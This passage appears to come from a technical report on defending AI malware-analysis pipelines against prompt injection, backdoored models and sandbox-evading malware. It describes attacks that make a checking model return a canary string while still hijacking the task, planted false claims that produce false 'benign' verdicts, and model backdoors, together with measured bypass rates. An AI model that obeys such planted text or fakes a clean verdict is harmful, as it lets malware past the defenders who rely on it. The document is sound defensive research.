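*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small sets of passages by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the sets. A proof limits how far poisoned passages can move the resulting embedding, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The proof requires most of the sets to be clean, which is stricter than requiring most of the passages to be clean. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. Two poisoned passages leave 28 clean pairs, but three leave only 21, so the proof covers at most two poisoned passages out of ten.

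In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker can defeat a consistency check by writing several false documents that support each other. Their system instead measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate model and discards the outliers. The proof assumes that fewer than half of the documents are poisoned and that the poisoned ones stand out from the clean ones in that model's internal state. They note that not every false document will stand out in this way.

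### When the attacker wrote the whole artefact

None of these guarantees usually applies to malware analysis. If one attacker wrote the whole program, every part comes from that attacker, however the program is divided. There is then no honest majority of parts, and the attacker can plant text in as many as necessary.

Voting on parts of a program would fail even without planted text. If one of a program's 100 functions encrypted the user's files for ransom and a different model read each function, 99 models could correctly find nothing wrong and outvote the one that found the ransomware. The pipeline would have to raise an alarm if any part looked harmful. But if each model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless functions, independently, a clean program with 100 functions would raise an alarm 63% of the time. The attacker would also need to fool only the model reading the harmful function, and could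 put the planted text in that function.

Splitting exposure by type of evidence avoids some of these problems. The code reader and the execution reader each examine the whole program, so harmful behaviour can show up in both kinds of evidence. This approach relies on some kinds of evidence being harder to fake than others, rather than on an honest majority, and no certificate measures how hard each kind is to fake.

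The honest-majority assumption is more realistic when the evidence comes from several independent sources. In an investigation of a network break-in, the attacker may control one server's logs but not those of the firewall, the cloud provider or the company that handles logins. RobustRAG's method could treat each source as one group. The defender would have to group the evidence by who controlled its content, because an outsider can create a thousand log entries by sending a web server a thousand requests. The same outsider can sometimes get text into several logs, for example by typing it as a username.

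The required lead is larger if the attacker can alter existing sources instead of only adding new ones. Each altered source can move a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the lead must be more than twice the number of altered sources. If seven sources split 6–1, the result would survive two altered sources but not three.

### A weak checker beside a strong analyst

Many pipelines save money by having a small, fast model screen the input before a stronger one reads it. Check Point Research's *PuzzleMask* (2026) tested this arrangement with forbidden requests hidden in ordinary-looking prose. Four small models had blocked the same requests in plain form, but they let through every hidden version they received. GPT-5, which had more time to reason and could run code, found the hidden request and acted on it in 17 of 18 trials. The screen failed because the stronger model could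 understand text that the small ones couldn't.

Using the same model twice doesn't solve this. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested a screen that combined fixed rules with a second call to the model it was protecting. The screen failed after 39 rounds against an attacker who kept revising the attack, sooner than any other defence in the extended test. The experiment concerned leaked passwords and codes, and each defence had only one extended run, so the order may be partly luck.

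A weak model may still be useful as a second analyst, because it can't follow a hidden instruction that it can't decode, and it may judge the rest of the file normally. The risk depends on how the pipeline uses its verdict. If "safe" from the weak model lets a file skip the stronger analyst, an attacker needs to fool only the weak one. In a majority vote, two weak models can outvote a strong one that has found the malware. If the pipeline acts on any "malicious" verdict, a weak model can't overrule the strong one's detection, though its own mistakes will add false alarms.

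### A second supplier as a check on a poisoned model

A model from another supplier is most valuable when the problem is in the first model. Someone who tampers with a model's training can give it a backdoor that makes it return "benign" when an artefact contains a particular pattern. Running that model again on unchanged input would give the same false pass. Paraphrasing or stripping the input would help only if it removed the pattern. Showing different parts of the material to several readers built on that model has the same limit, since the backdoor could affect all of them.

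An independently trained model is unlikely to respond to the same pattern, so it can disagree even when it reads the same text. For this purpose, the comparison works as long as the two models haven't been tampered with in the same way, even if they tend to make the same mistakes on hard files.

Models sold under different brand names may not be independent, because they can be built on the same base model or trained on the same poisoned data. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer should ask each supplier which base model it uses, and test whether the two products make suspiciously similar mistakes. The second model should also get its input through separate tools where possible, since a tampered decompiler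 would mislead both models if they shared it.

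## Canary checks: testing the analyst with answers known in advance

In a canary check, the defender already knows the right answer, so the check needs no second verdict. Rerunning an analysis or comparing several readers, by contrast, can reveal an attack only if two verdicts differ. The defender can run a canary check on every file, place markers inside a long file, or mix whole files with known verdicts into the queue.

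### Known-answer detection

The test for individual files is called known-answer detection. *PromptLocate* (2025) traces it to a brief suggestion in a social media post, which researchers later formalised. It takes one extra model call before the analyst reads the artefact:

1. Software generates a random string, such as seven letters, and keeps a copy.
2. It writes a prompt telling a checking model to repeat the string and ignore everything after it, then adds the artefact.
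3. It searches the model's reply for the string.
4. If the string is there, the artefact goes on to the analyst. If not, the software flags the artefact, because something in it has probably drawn the model away from its instruction.

The software writes an instruction, *s*(*k*), to repeat a secret string *k*, and appends the artefact *x* to it. It gives the combined text to the checking model *g* and flags *x* if *k* is missing from the output, *g*(*s*(*k*) + *x*). A string of seven random capital letters has about 8 billion possible values, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing it.

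This method uses a model that readily obeys planted text as an alarm, though the same trait makes it a bad analyst. An ordinary model obeys such text too erratically to be a reliable alarm, and *PromptLocate* reports that it produces many false alarms and many misses.

*DataSentinel* (2025) trains a checking model, which is told to return a known string, to be easy to hijack. During training, one process searches for planted text that would take over the model doing the real work while the checking model still returns the string. An opposing process adjusts the checking model so that it omits the string whenever the input contains planted instructions and returns it otherwise. The trained model raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of existing attacks.

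DataSentinel's results came from tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction, and they don't reliably carry over to other settings. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) found that two simple attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against DataSentinel, but two others succeeded about 37% of the time. According to the paper, this is likely because DataSentinel's training was too specialised.

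Programs might cause more false alarms than ordinary prose, because some legitimate programs contain instructions for their own language models, and a checking model trained to be easily hijacked might follow them. A security team should measure the false alarm rate on its own harmless files before relying on the published rate.

### How planted text can return the secret

The secret string is in the same prompt as the planted text, so a checking model that obeys the planted text can repeat the string even though the attacker never learns it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this a structural vulnerability, because an attack can make the model return the secret and still carry out the attacker's task.

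Suppose the checking model follows the defender's instruction with probability *a* and the planted text with probability *b*. An ordinary attack produces some other output when the model obeys it, so the check misses the attack with probability *a*. If the attacker has written the text to return the string, the string appears whichever instruction the model follows:

chance of a miss = *a* + *b*

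With *a* at 5% and *b* at 90%, the miss rate rises from 5% to 95%. The check then catches the attack only when the model follows neither instruction. Training a model to be easily hijacked lowers *a* but raises *b*, so it doesn't help against this attack.

An attack published in July 2025 demonstrated the problem on DataSentinel's own checking model. The planted text had one effect during the check and another during the real task. The attack required no access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and no automated search for effective wording. The researchers tried it with seven kinds of attacker's task, using 600 inputs for each. For six of them, the checking model caught between 1.3% and 12.7% of the inputs. It caught 53.5% for the seventh, summarising, which had been part of its training. Up to 88.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 both passed the check and made that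 model do the attacker's task.

Those inputs contained only the attacker's text, which made the attack stronger and easier for a person to notice. A few planted lines in a large program might work less often.

The researchers also argued that DataSentinel's training had made the checking model worse. The model missed 4.5% to 11.7% of these attacks before training and 46.5% to 98.7% afterwards. But before training it also flagged 79% to 100% of clean inputs, so its lower miss rate doesn't show that it was better at recognising attacks.

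Later attacks did at least as well. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes an automated search that used the checking model's weights, but not the secret string, to find a 20-token ending for planted text. The ending passed the check every time on tasks not used in the search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also bypassed DataSentinel in every case it tested, with text that redefined the model's task instead of openly replacing it.

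### Attempts to repair the check

The defender can try to fix this by keeping the wording of the instruction secret. This makes the attacker's work harder but doesn't remove the flaw, because planted text can still make the analyst respond differently to a request with a fixed answer than to a request about the file. Secrecy may also be hard to maintain. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial forensic product gives all its customers the same prompts, so an attacker can study them offline.

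Replacing the string with a question whose answer is not in the prompt, such as a sum, wouldn't help much either, because the planted text can change the analysis without stopping the model from doing the sum.

A defender could also train the checking model on attacks that make it return the string. But attackers can phrase these in endless ways, and the training would have conflicting aims, because the model would have to obey planted text in general yet disobey it when it leads to the right answer. Training the model to produce unrelated output for any contaminated input would remove the conflict, but the check would then be an ordinary classifier and make the same kinds of errors as any other.

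*PromptLocate* builds on known-answer detection by dividing the input into segments and searching for the ones that contain planted instructions. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which used simulated agent tasks, it lowered the success rate of fixed attacks only slightly, from 85.4% to 81.2% in banking, from 100% to 96.2% in Slack messaging and from 76.4% to 75.0% in travel. Against adaptive attacks, it lowered the success rate from 81.9% to 37.5% in banking, but the rate in travel was still 55.0%.

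*PIShield* (2025) detects injections using the model's internal features, so it doesn't rely on a secret that the model can repeat. Attackers may still find other ways to evade it.

With known-answer detection in its present form, a missing string is a good reason to hold a file for review, but a returned string is only weak evidence that the file is safe. The check should catch many of the crude, copied instructions found in real malware, but stronger analysts already tend to ignore these, so it may help them least.

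### When the canary passes and the verdict is wrong

A canary check can miss a false claim because the claim contains no instruction for the checking model to follow. If a malicious program contains text describing it as a legitimate security product, the checking model can still repeat the secret string as instructed. The file then passes the check, and the analyst may accept the description as true. Breitinger and colleagues note that DataSentinel, by design, does not flag such a file.

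Planted text can evade the check even when it contains an order. DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks in which the attacker only wanted to change the answer to the user's own question. An attacker who wants a false pass is in much the same position, because the analyst is already deciding whether the file is malicious and only has to decide wrongly. In a test on a different problem, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that DataSentinel flagged only 38.3% of requests designed to extract an application's hidden instructions, which often don't look like attempts to hijack the model.

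Other canaries are things a model should never use or reveal. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes fake tools with no legitimate use, so any call to one suggests the model is obeying planted text. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) proposes hiding secret strings in a system that answers questions from private documents. Software checks each piece of the reply for those strings before releasing it, and stops the reply if one appears. Neither kind of canary would detect a false pass, which involves no unauthorised action or leak.

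A defender could test the verdict more directly by using software to add a small, plainly malicious function to a copy of the file, then having the analyst judge the copy. If the verdict was still "benign", something in the file would be overriding clear evidence. This test might expose a broad false claim, such as that the program is a security product and is supposed to look suspicious. It would miss a false claim about one function, because the analyst could believe that claim and still condemn the added code. The idea is untested, and the defender would need to vary the added function so that attackers couldn't prepare an excuse for it.

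### Markers in long files

Markers can test whether an analyst has covered a whole file. This matters when an attacker buries harmful code in a large library or pads a file to fill the model's context window. The software inserts short markers with random values throughout a working copy of the file, and the analyst must list them with its verdict. A missing marker suggests that that part of the file never reached the model or that the model skipped it.

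The closest published method is in *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), which studies what models do with text inserted into documents. The researchers placed a one-sentence question at the start, middle or end of a document. Each question had a fixed answer that was unlikely to appear in the output otherwise, so an output containing it showed that the model had followed the inserted text.

Some questions also showed whether the model had read the inserted text without obeying it. For example, if the task was to count the people named in a document, the inserted question could name one more person. The model's count should then be one higher if it treated the question as part of the document, and unchanged if it skipped the question.

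The defender could test an AI analyst in a similar way by adding a harmless function to a program and asking for an inventory of all its functions. If the inventory included the new function, the analyst would have noticed it. The function could also contain a harmless instruction, such as a request to use a particular word in the report. If that word appeared, the analyst would be following instructions in the file.

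The spacing of the markers determines how large a gap can go undetected. With a marker every 10,000 characters, any continuous gap longer than that must contain at least one marker. A malicious function of 500 characters could easily fit between two markers, and adding many more would clutter the file.

Finding a marker is also much easier than understanding the code around it. In Cloudflare's experiment, some models missed malicious lines in files they had received in full, and those models might still have listed every marker correctly. A complete list shows that the text reached the model, but the defender can't safely infer more than that.

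When the pipeline truncates a file, its log is a better record than any marker. Markers are more useful when an agent chooses which parts to open, or when one model summarises sections for another. They may also need to survive decompilation, since a comment added to source code would disappear when the program is compiled.

An attacker who knows about the markers can plant text that changes the verdict but not the list. Random values stop the attacker from forging a list in advance, but the analyst can still copy the labels it sees. The software that inserted the markers should check the list and remove the markers before anyone uses the file as evidence.

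### Known cases in the queue

A defender can measure how often the analyst's verdicts are wrong by mixing files with known answers into its normal queue. Known malicious files measure its miss rate, and known clean files measure its false alarm rate. Some of the malicious files should contain planted text, including false claims. Software keeps the list of test files where the analyst can't read it, and intercepts the verdicts on those files before they can affect a real block list.

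Suppose the analyst catches all 300 planted malicious files. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up. If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 300 cases, the limit is about 1%. An analyst that misses 1% of such files would have a 4.9% chance of getting all 300 right. The table gives the limit for other results.

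| Planted cases | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit applies to the mix of attacks in the test. If the 300 files contain five types of planted text in equal numbers, the limit for each type is 4.9%, because each has only 60 cases. If only 10 files contained false claims, the limit for false claims would be 26%, even if the analyst caught all 10.

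Planted cases, however many there are, cannot bound the miss rate for a kind of attack they leave out. Suppose 95% of real attacks resemble the planted ones and the analyst misses 1% of them. If the remaining 5% use a new technique that works 90% of the time, the overall miss rate is about 5.5%, and most of the misses come from the new technique. An adaptive attacker will look for such a technique, so a good score on last year's planted text may be a poor predictor of how well the analyst catches current attacks.

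The cases also need to be independent. Three hundred copies of one program with the same comment are closer to one case than to 300. Real attackers do copy each other's text, so a test set should include some familiar wording, but placed in many different programs.

Testing for false alarms takes many clean files. Confirming a rate as low as the 0.1% in the earlier example would require the analyst to judge about 3,000 of them without a false alarm. A security team may have plenty of files in its archive that it could use, but it has to be sure they are harmless. If an earlier AI analyst labeled them, the new one could score well by repeating the old one's mistakes.

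Regular testing can also show when an analyst gets worse, perhaps after a supplier updates the model. Suppose a team plants 30 malicious files a day and investigates whenever the analyst misses two or more. If the miss rate rises from 1% to 10%, the team has an 82% chance of noticing on the first day. While the rate stays at 1%, the team would investigate needlessly on about 4% of days. This check can detect a general decline but doesn't identify which real files the analyst has misjudged, so the team would have to re-examine the files the analyst passed since the last good result.

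### Making the test cases realistic

Airports use a similar method because real weapons are rare and screeners seldom learn about the ones they miss. Threat image projection software adds pictures of guns, knives or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices them, and then reveals that the item was a test. These tests also give screeners practice and help keep them alert.

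A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn from planted cases, and its attention doesn't fade during monotonous work. The airport method is therefore a precedent for measuring errors, but it offers little evidence that planted cases would improve an AI analyst. How often the tests appear may also matter less. In the example queue, 300 planted files would outnumber the 10 real attacks, which would change what a person expected to find. A model that starts each file in a fresh session can't detect this, though an agent that retains information from earlier files might.

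The analyst shouldn't be able to recognise a test file. Well-known malware makes a poor test because the model may have seen a published analysis of it during training. Recent, unpublished files are better, as long as they resemble the files in the normal queue in size, format and origin. If every test file is a small script and most real files are large programs, the measured miss rate will probably be too low.

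*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes the same problem with honeytokens, which are fake credentials placed where a thief may find them. Fakes made from a template can differ from real credentials in their opening characters, length or checksum. If a thief picks one at random from *m* real credentials and *k* fakes, the chance of picking a fake is *k*/(*m* + *k*). That chance can fall sharply if some clue reveals which credentials are real.

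The team must also decide in advance what counts as catching a planted case. Breitinger and colleagues count an error caused by planted text as a successful attack unless the model gives a warning specific enough to direct the examiner to the error. The same rule would suit planted cases, since nearly any report can include a general caution that results may be unreliable.

Some test files should also go to the human reviewer. Breitinger and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to check an automated result less carefully than one's own work. If the analyst wrongly clears a test file and the reviewer approves the report, the team learns that its human check failed too. The reviewer should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests.

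## Comparing the report with what the program does

Planted text can change an analyst's conclusions about a program without changing what the program does. A defender can therefore run the program in an isolated environment (a sandbox) and compare the record of its behaviour with the analyst's report. To falsify that record, the attacker has to write a program that behaves differently during the test. This takes more work than adding a comment, though malware authors have been doing it for more than a decade.

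### Matching each claim with evidence

The defender first has to split the report into separate claims, because each kind needs different evidence. A verdict such as "benign" can't be compared directly with a log of files and connections.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains a certain web address | The address at a known position in the file | A complete search of the decoded file |
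| The program can record keystrokes | Code that does this, and a path by which the program reaches it | Proof that no path leads to that code |
| The program makes no network connections | An analysis of all its code | One connection in any run |
| The program is harmless | No single record | One clearly harmful action in any run |

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes four levels of evidence about code: whether it is present in the file, referenced by other code, reachable when the program runs, or actually executed. A string that names a password-stealing feature shows only that the string is present, and a harmless program could contain the same string. A string that describes the program as a backup tool doesn't show that the program backs anything up.

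The defender also has to judge the reliability of a record separately from the reliability of its contents. If a trusted tracing tool records that the program sent a message, that is good evidence that it did. But the attacker wrote the message, so its contents may be false, and the analyst should not follow any instructions in it.

### What a run can settle

Suppose an analyst reports that a program makes no network connections, but the sandbox log shows one. If software confirms that the connection came from this program and not from another process on the machine, the report is wrong, however good its reasoning looks. This doesn't prove an attack, since the analyst could have just missed the network code, but the file needs another look either way.

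A quiet run proves much less. It shows that the program made no connection on that machine, in those few minutes, with those inputs. If a share *m* of the files that the analyst passed are malicious, and a run exposes a share *s* of the malicious ones, the share of malicious files among those with quiet runs is:

*m*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ms*)

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 passed files are malicious. If a run exposes 60% of them, 20 malicious files remain among the 970 that showed no harmful behavior, or 2.1%. If a run exposes only 20%, 40 remain among 990, or 4.0%, which is hardly better than the original 5%. The formula assumes that harmless files never look harmful when they run. The defender seldom knows *s*, and it is probably lowest for attackers who expect a sandbox. A pipeline should therefore raise an alarm if a file judged "benign" behaves harmfully in a run, but it shouldn't overturn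 a "malicious" verdict because a run showed no harmful behavior.

A program's behaviour may not reveal its purpose, even when it does a lot during a run. A backup program and a data-stealing program both read large numbers of files and send them to a server. Microsoft notes that many behaviours, such as protection against reverse engineering, don't clearly indicate whether software is malicious.

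This makes the check less useful against false claims. If a model has accepted a false claim that a program is a security product, as in Choi and colleagues' experiment, running the program might only confirm behaviour that the model has already explained away. To test the claim, the defender needs evidence of where the program came from, such as whether it sends its data to the supposed maker's servers.

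### Paired programs with known behaviour

Researchers can measure how often a model accepts a false claim only if they know what the program really does. Santos-Grueiro built a benchmark for this purpose, RARE-Bench, from small, harmless Linux programs. Each has a clean version, an adversarial version with planted content, and a control version with extra content that is not an attack. Software runs the versions on fixed inputs and checks that their output, exit status and declared side effects match. A match confirms that the planted content hasn't changed the behaviour in question, though it doesn't prove the versions equivalent in every respect. Separate programs for which the claim is true show whether a defence also rejects true claims.

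The largest of the three studies tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 30 programs, with 11,520 model calls in total. With no defence, the models endorsed the planted conclusion only 3.9 percentage points more often for adversarial programs than for clean ones (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 9.6). Santos-Grueiro defined the exact targets only after collecting the responses, and so treats this study as exploratory.

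The next study fixed its targets in advance and tested two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on 20 new programs, giving 40 program–model pairs. The models proposed the unsafe action that the planted text called for in 35 of the 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones. When software marked the program's content as data and kept it separate from the analyst's instructions, the models still proposed the action in 15 cases.

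RARE-Guard, the accompanying defence, doesn't rely on the model to resist. Ordinary software compares each proposed action with a list of permitted tools, limits on their use and the human analyst's own permissions. It refused all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests that came from the human analyst. (Only 8 of those 40 cases met the study's standard for completing the task, so permission to act didn't mean that the analysis went well.)

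A false pass needs no forbidden action, so this part of RARE-Guard wouldn't stop one. The part that checks claims is more relevant.

### Several records from one source

RARE-Guard can check claims in two ways. Its Support Gate checks whether the model cites enough records of the right kind. Its Provenance Gate also counts records from the same source as one. Santos-Grueiro applied both to identical draft reports, so differences between model runs can't explain the results. In the table, the merged reports combine output from three reverse-engineering tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, on 16 further programs.

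| Claim tested | Accepted when records count separately | Accepted when grouped by origin |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, 20 programs | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| True claim, 20 programs | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| False claim, merged reports | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| True claim, merged reports | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| False claim, clean programs in merged reports | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |

The merged reports were so vulnerable because one planted item appeared in the output of all three tools. The model cited three records, and the Support Gate counted them as three pieces of evidence. The mistake was treating the tools' agreement as corroboration. Each tool had accurately reported what was in the file, unlike a panel of models that all make the same error.

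In half of the 16 programs, the three records pointed to the same place in the file. In the other half, they pointed to different places but derived from one earlier item. Grouping by location alone accepted the false claim in all 16 of those cases. Only a broader rule, which traced each record back to the common source, rejected it.

To confirm that grouping caused the difference, Santos-Grueiro replaced the record of origins with one in which every item had its own source. The Provenance Gate then made the same decisions as the Support Gate in all 384 cases.

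Using only one tool doesn't solve the problem. The Support Gate accepted no false claims in the 48 single-tool drafts from adversarial programs, but 47 of those drafts cited no suitable evidence. The gate accepted all 16 true claims with Ghidra, but only 9 of 16 with r2pipe and 5 of 16 with angr. It is better to keep several tools in the pipeline and record where each result came from.

### One claim through the rule

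Suppose planted content leads an analyst to report that a program can steal saved passwords. The analyst cites three records, one from each tool, that show code referring to the same planted item. Suppose also that the rule for this kind of claim requires two suitable pieces of evidence. RARE-Guard handles the claim as follows:

1. The model submits the claim with an identifier for each record. Software looks up the identifiers in a table that the model can't see or change. If one is missing, the software doesn't validate the claim.
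2. The software discards records that can't support this kind of claim. A bare string wouldn't count, because text alone can't show that a program has a capability. In this example, all three records count as evidence about the program's structure.
3. It compares the number of remaining records with the threshold. Three is more than two, so the Support Gate would accept the claim.
4. The Provenance Gate looks up where the records came from, finds that all three describe the same item, and merges them into one group.
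5. It applies the same threshold again. One group is less than two, so it marks the claim "insufficient". The observations stay on file, but the report can't present the claim as established.

If a later run records the program opening the browser's password store and copying its contents, that event is evidence with a separate origin. The claim would then have two groups of evidence, one of them a record of actual behaviour, and could pass.

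The final report also has to follow the gate's decision. The model repeated the false claim in all 32 merged cases that contained it, in a free-text answer that the gate did not control. Santos-Grueiro therefore added software that writes the report only from claims that have been through the gate, with their status attached. A pipeline that checks a structured list of claims and then lets the model write its own summary would lose much of the benefit of checking.

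### What the RARE results leave open

The Provenance Gate finds only the connections in its table, so it doesn't prove that the remaining groups are independent. Once a pipeline has flattened its tool output into plain text, later software can't reliably reconstruct where each item came from. Grouping also left other errors in place. The gate accepted the false claim in 6 of 32 cases with clean programs and 4 of 32 with control programs. Across a wider set of 320 cases, the share in which the system both completed the task and decided correctly rose only from 40.6% to 47.8%.

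Some parts of RARE-Guard were not tested by an attack. On the 16 further programs, the models saw the planted text in 32 sessions but never proposed the unsafe action, so the permission check had nothing to block. The control that keeps unproven notes from becoming established facts when the analyst reuses them was also untested, because no draft upgraded a note without new evidence. The programs were also synthetic and harmless, and Santos-Grueiro warns that the results may not carry over to other pipelines.

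A further limit applies to AI analysts because the merged reports tested claims that a program had a capability it lacked. Accepting such a claim would produce a false accusation, whereas a false pass comes from accepting that a program lacks a harmful capability it has. The gate can require evidence that a program steals passwords, but no single record could show that a program does nothing harmful.

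A pipeline could apply the same rule to innocent explanations. If the tools find code that reads the browser's password store, and only text inside the file suggests a harmless reason, the pipeline would mark the behaviour "unexplained" and withhold the "benign" verdict. Honest developers also describe their programs in such text, so the rule would raise false alarms unless the defender had separate evidence, such as a record of where the software came from. Nobody appears to have tested this version of the rule.

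### Why harmful programs stay quiet

A program may do nothing in a sandbox because it has detected the test. Early malware checked for signs of a virtual machine, and later malware measured timing or looked for traces of a real user. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Digital Parasite" Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion* describes a data-stealing program called LummaC2 that analyses the geometry of mouse movements to judge whether a person is making them. The article also reports that, according to the security company Picus, evading virtual machines and sandboxes is the fourth most common technique in the company's malware collection.

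Researchers can estimate how much a sandbox misses by disabling the program's checks. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) uses small language models to analyze records of runs that ended early and write rules for skipping the instructions responsible. One example, StealC, checks the computer's memory and language settings and looks for an antivirus emulator. It also exits if a built-in expiry date has passed, so an ordinary run after that date would show none of the theft the program was built to carry out.

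They tried this on 334 malware samples that other tools had marked as evasive. They ran each sample normally at least four times and kept the run that showed the most behaviour. With the checks disabled, 264 samples (79%) showed new behaviour. Because the researchers chose evasive samples, this figure doesn't estimate how much malware in general hides its behaviour. It also combines results from four models, four kinds of prompt and up to three rounds of attempts, and the best single combination succeeded on 27.5% of samples. One new type of behaviour was enough to count as a success, and skipping instructions might make a program do something it would never do when run normally. Still, the result shows that a defender can repeat a quiet run several times and learn little, because the same check may stop the program every time.

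Sandboxes also lack some of the traces that everyday AI software leaves on ordinary computers. In *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces on seven sandbox platforms and three real computers, and found twelve that appeared only on the real computers. By contrast, 269 traditional checks for virtual machines no longer separated the two groups well. The real computers triggered about 9% of those checks on average and the sandboxes 2–8%, partly because Windows 11 now turns on some virtualisation features by default.

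The real computers were powerful machines that the researchers had equipped with AI tools. Malware that ran only on computers with such tools would also miss many ordinary victims, so the method suits attackers who target software developers better than those who target everyone. The study shows that real computers and sandboxes differ in this way, but it doesn't show that malware already uses the difference to avoid sandboxes. Removing the difference may take a lot of work, because simple fakes fail closer inspection and a convincing sandbox would need working, regularly updated AI software.

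### How long to run a program, and on how many machines

Some malware waits before it acts. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does every second count?*, measured how much more longer sandbox runs reveal. Most samples ran for either less than two minutes or more than ten, but 98% of the blocks of code that ran at all did so in the first two minutes. That supports a limit of about two minutes for routine work, twice the 60 seconds that Choi's collector allows. But the 98% doesn't account for code that never ran during the runs because the program was waiting for a date, a user or a command. An attacker who knows the time limit can also make the program wait until it has passed.

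Running a program on different computers may help more than running it for longer. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues studied 7.6 million runs recorded on 5.4 million real Windows computers in 2018. Across computers, the number of actions varied six times as much for malware as for harmless programs, and the number of files created varied fifteen times as much. The number of actions varied much less between runs weeks apart on the same computer.

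One reason is that malware adapts to the system it runs on. The Ramnit worm, for instance, uses a certain exploit only if it lacks administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7. A sandbox with any other setup would not record that behaviour.

A few machines can reveal much of the variation. File names collected from three computers matched, on average, 90% of a sample's runs, and using more than four brought little improvement. A pipeline could therefore run a suspicious program on three or four differently configured systems. These would still be less varied than the real computers in the study, and if the program can detect one sandbox, it might detect all of them.

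If a run showed no harmful behaviour, the comparison should record why, as far as the software can determine. A normal exit after two minutes is weak evidence that the program is harmless. If the program checked for a virtual machine and then exited, that is a reason for suspicion, although some legitimate programs also refuse to run in virtual machines to prevent copying. If the program crashed or lacked a file it needed, the pipeline should mark its behaviour "not tested".

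### Malware that needs an operator

Some programs act only when a person sends commands. Elastic's *Unveiling malware behavior trends* says its collection of malware runs leaves out long-term and interactive activity. Attackers often carry out later steps by hand, such as moving to other computers on the network, so an unattended sandbox seldom records them.

macOS.Gaslight, the Mac backdoor with the fake system messages, needs both an operator and a configuration that is not in the file. The operator supplies the credential for its Telegram control channel, the chat to use and the encryption key when the program starts. Once connected, the operator can open a command shell, stop other programs or collect files. SentinelLABS had none of these settings and based its analysis on a static examination.

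We can therefore only infer what a sandbox would have recorded. Without the credential, the program could not have logged in to its control channel, so a run would probably have shown no commands and no stolen data leaving the machine. It might have shown a failed start or an attempt to reach Telegram. The configuration has settings for installing the program permanently and for preparing its data-collection script, but SentinelLABS couldn't establish exactly how the program uses them. A run without those settings might not have shown the installation or the script preparation.

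Even a run with the right settings would have left gaps, because the program encrypts its messages and rejects connections that a standard monitoring proxy has intercepted. It also removes the Telegram credential from its own error output, so a defender who captured its logs couldn't use the credential to read the operator's chat history.

The static evidence was much better. The file contains the names of all 15 configuration settings in plain text, along with the encoded data-collection script. An analyst that decoded the script would have strong evidence of theft without running anything. But the file also contains the fake system messages, and if they stopped the AI analyst, the defender could be left with an unfinished analysis and a run that showed little suspicious activity.

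### Attacker-written text in execution logs

A sandbox log can contain planted text, because the program chooses the names of the files it creates, the commands it runs and the data it sends. If a language model reads the log, any of these can carry an injected instruction or a false claim. The program can even write a file that looks like a report from the sandbox, which a model might mistake for the sandbox's own conclusion.

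The defender can reduce this risk by having ordinary software compare the log with the report. The software needs only a short list of events, such as "connected to the network" or "changed 400 documents", and can ignore any text the events contain. If the analyst reported no network connections and the list includes one, the software can detect the conflict without a model reading anything.

Some conflicts require more detail. For example, someone has to examine the contents of 400 changed documents to decide whether a program encrypted them or corrected their formatting. A model can do this as long as the pipeline keeps each event separate from the text it carried. The pipeline should also link a logged message to the string in the file that produced it, so the two don't count as separate evidence.

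### What caught AI-related malware in practice

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, collected by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The samples ranged from ransomware partly written by a language model to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename. Only 12 had appeared on the customers' computers that Palo Alto Networks monitors. Most of the others were demonstrations, samples that security teams had submitted to test their own defences, or conventional malware with AI branding.

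Palo Alto Networks reports that its products detected and blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. The products ran samples in a sandbox, monitored their behaviour, and looked for unusual code signatures and signs of packed or encrypted content. Seven of the 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that switched off Windows Defender and deleted file backups. A false description in the file would not have hidden those actions from a tool that watched for them.

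The most widespread sample was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. Its valid digital signature at first made static detection less likely. The monitoring software detected that the signer was rare within the affected organisation and that the file appeared to be packed or encrypted. The final verdict was based on a sandbox analysis. The signature was evidence of who had signed the file, but it was weak evidence that the file was safe. The certificate has since been revoked.

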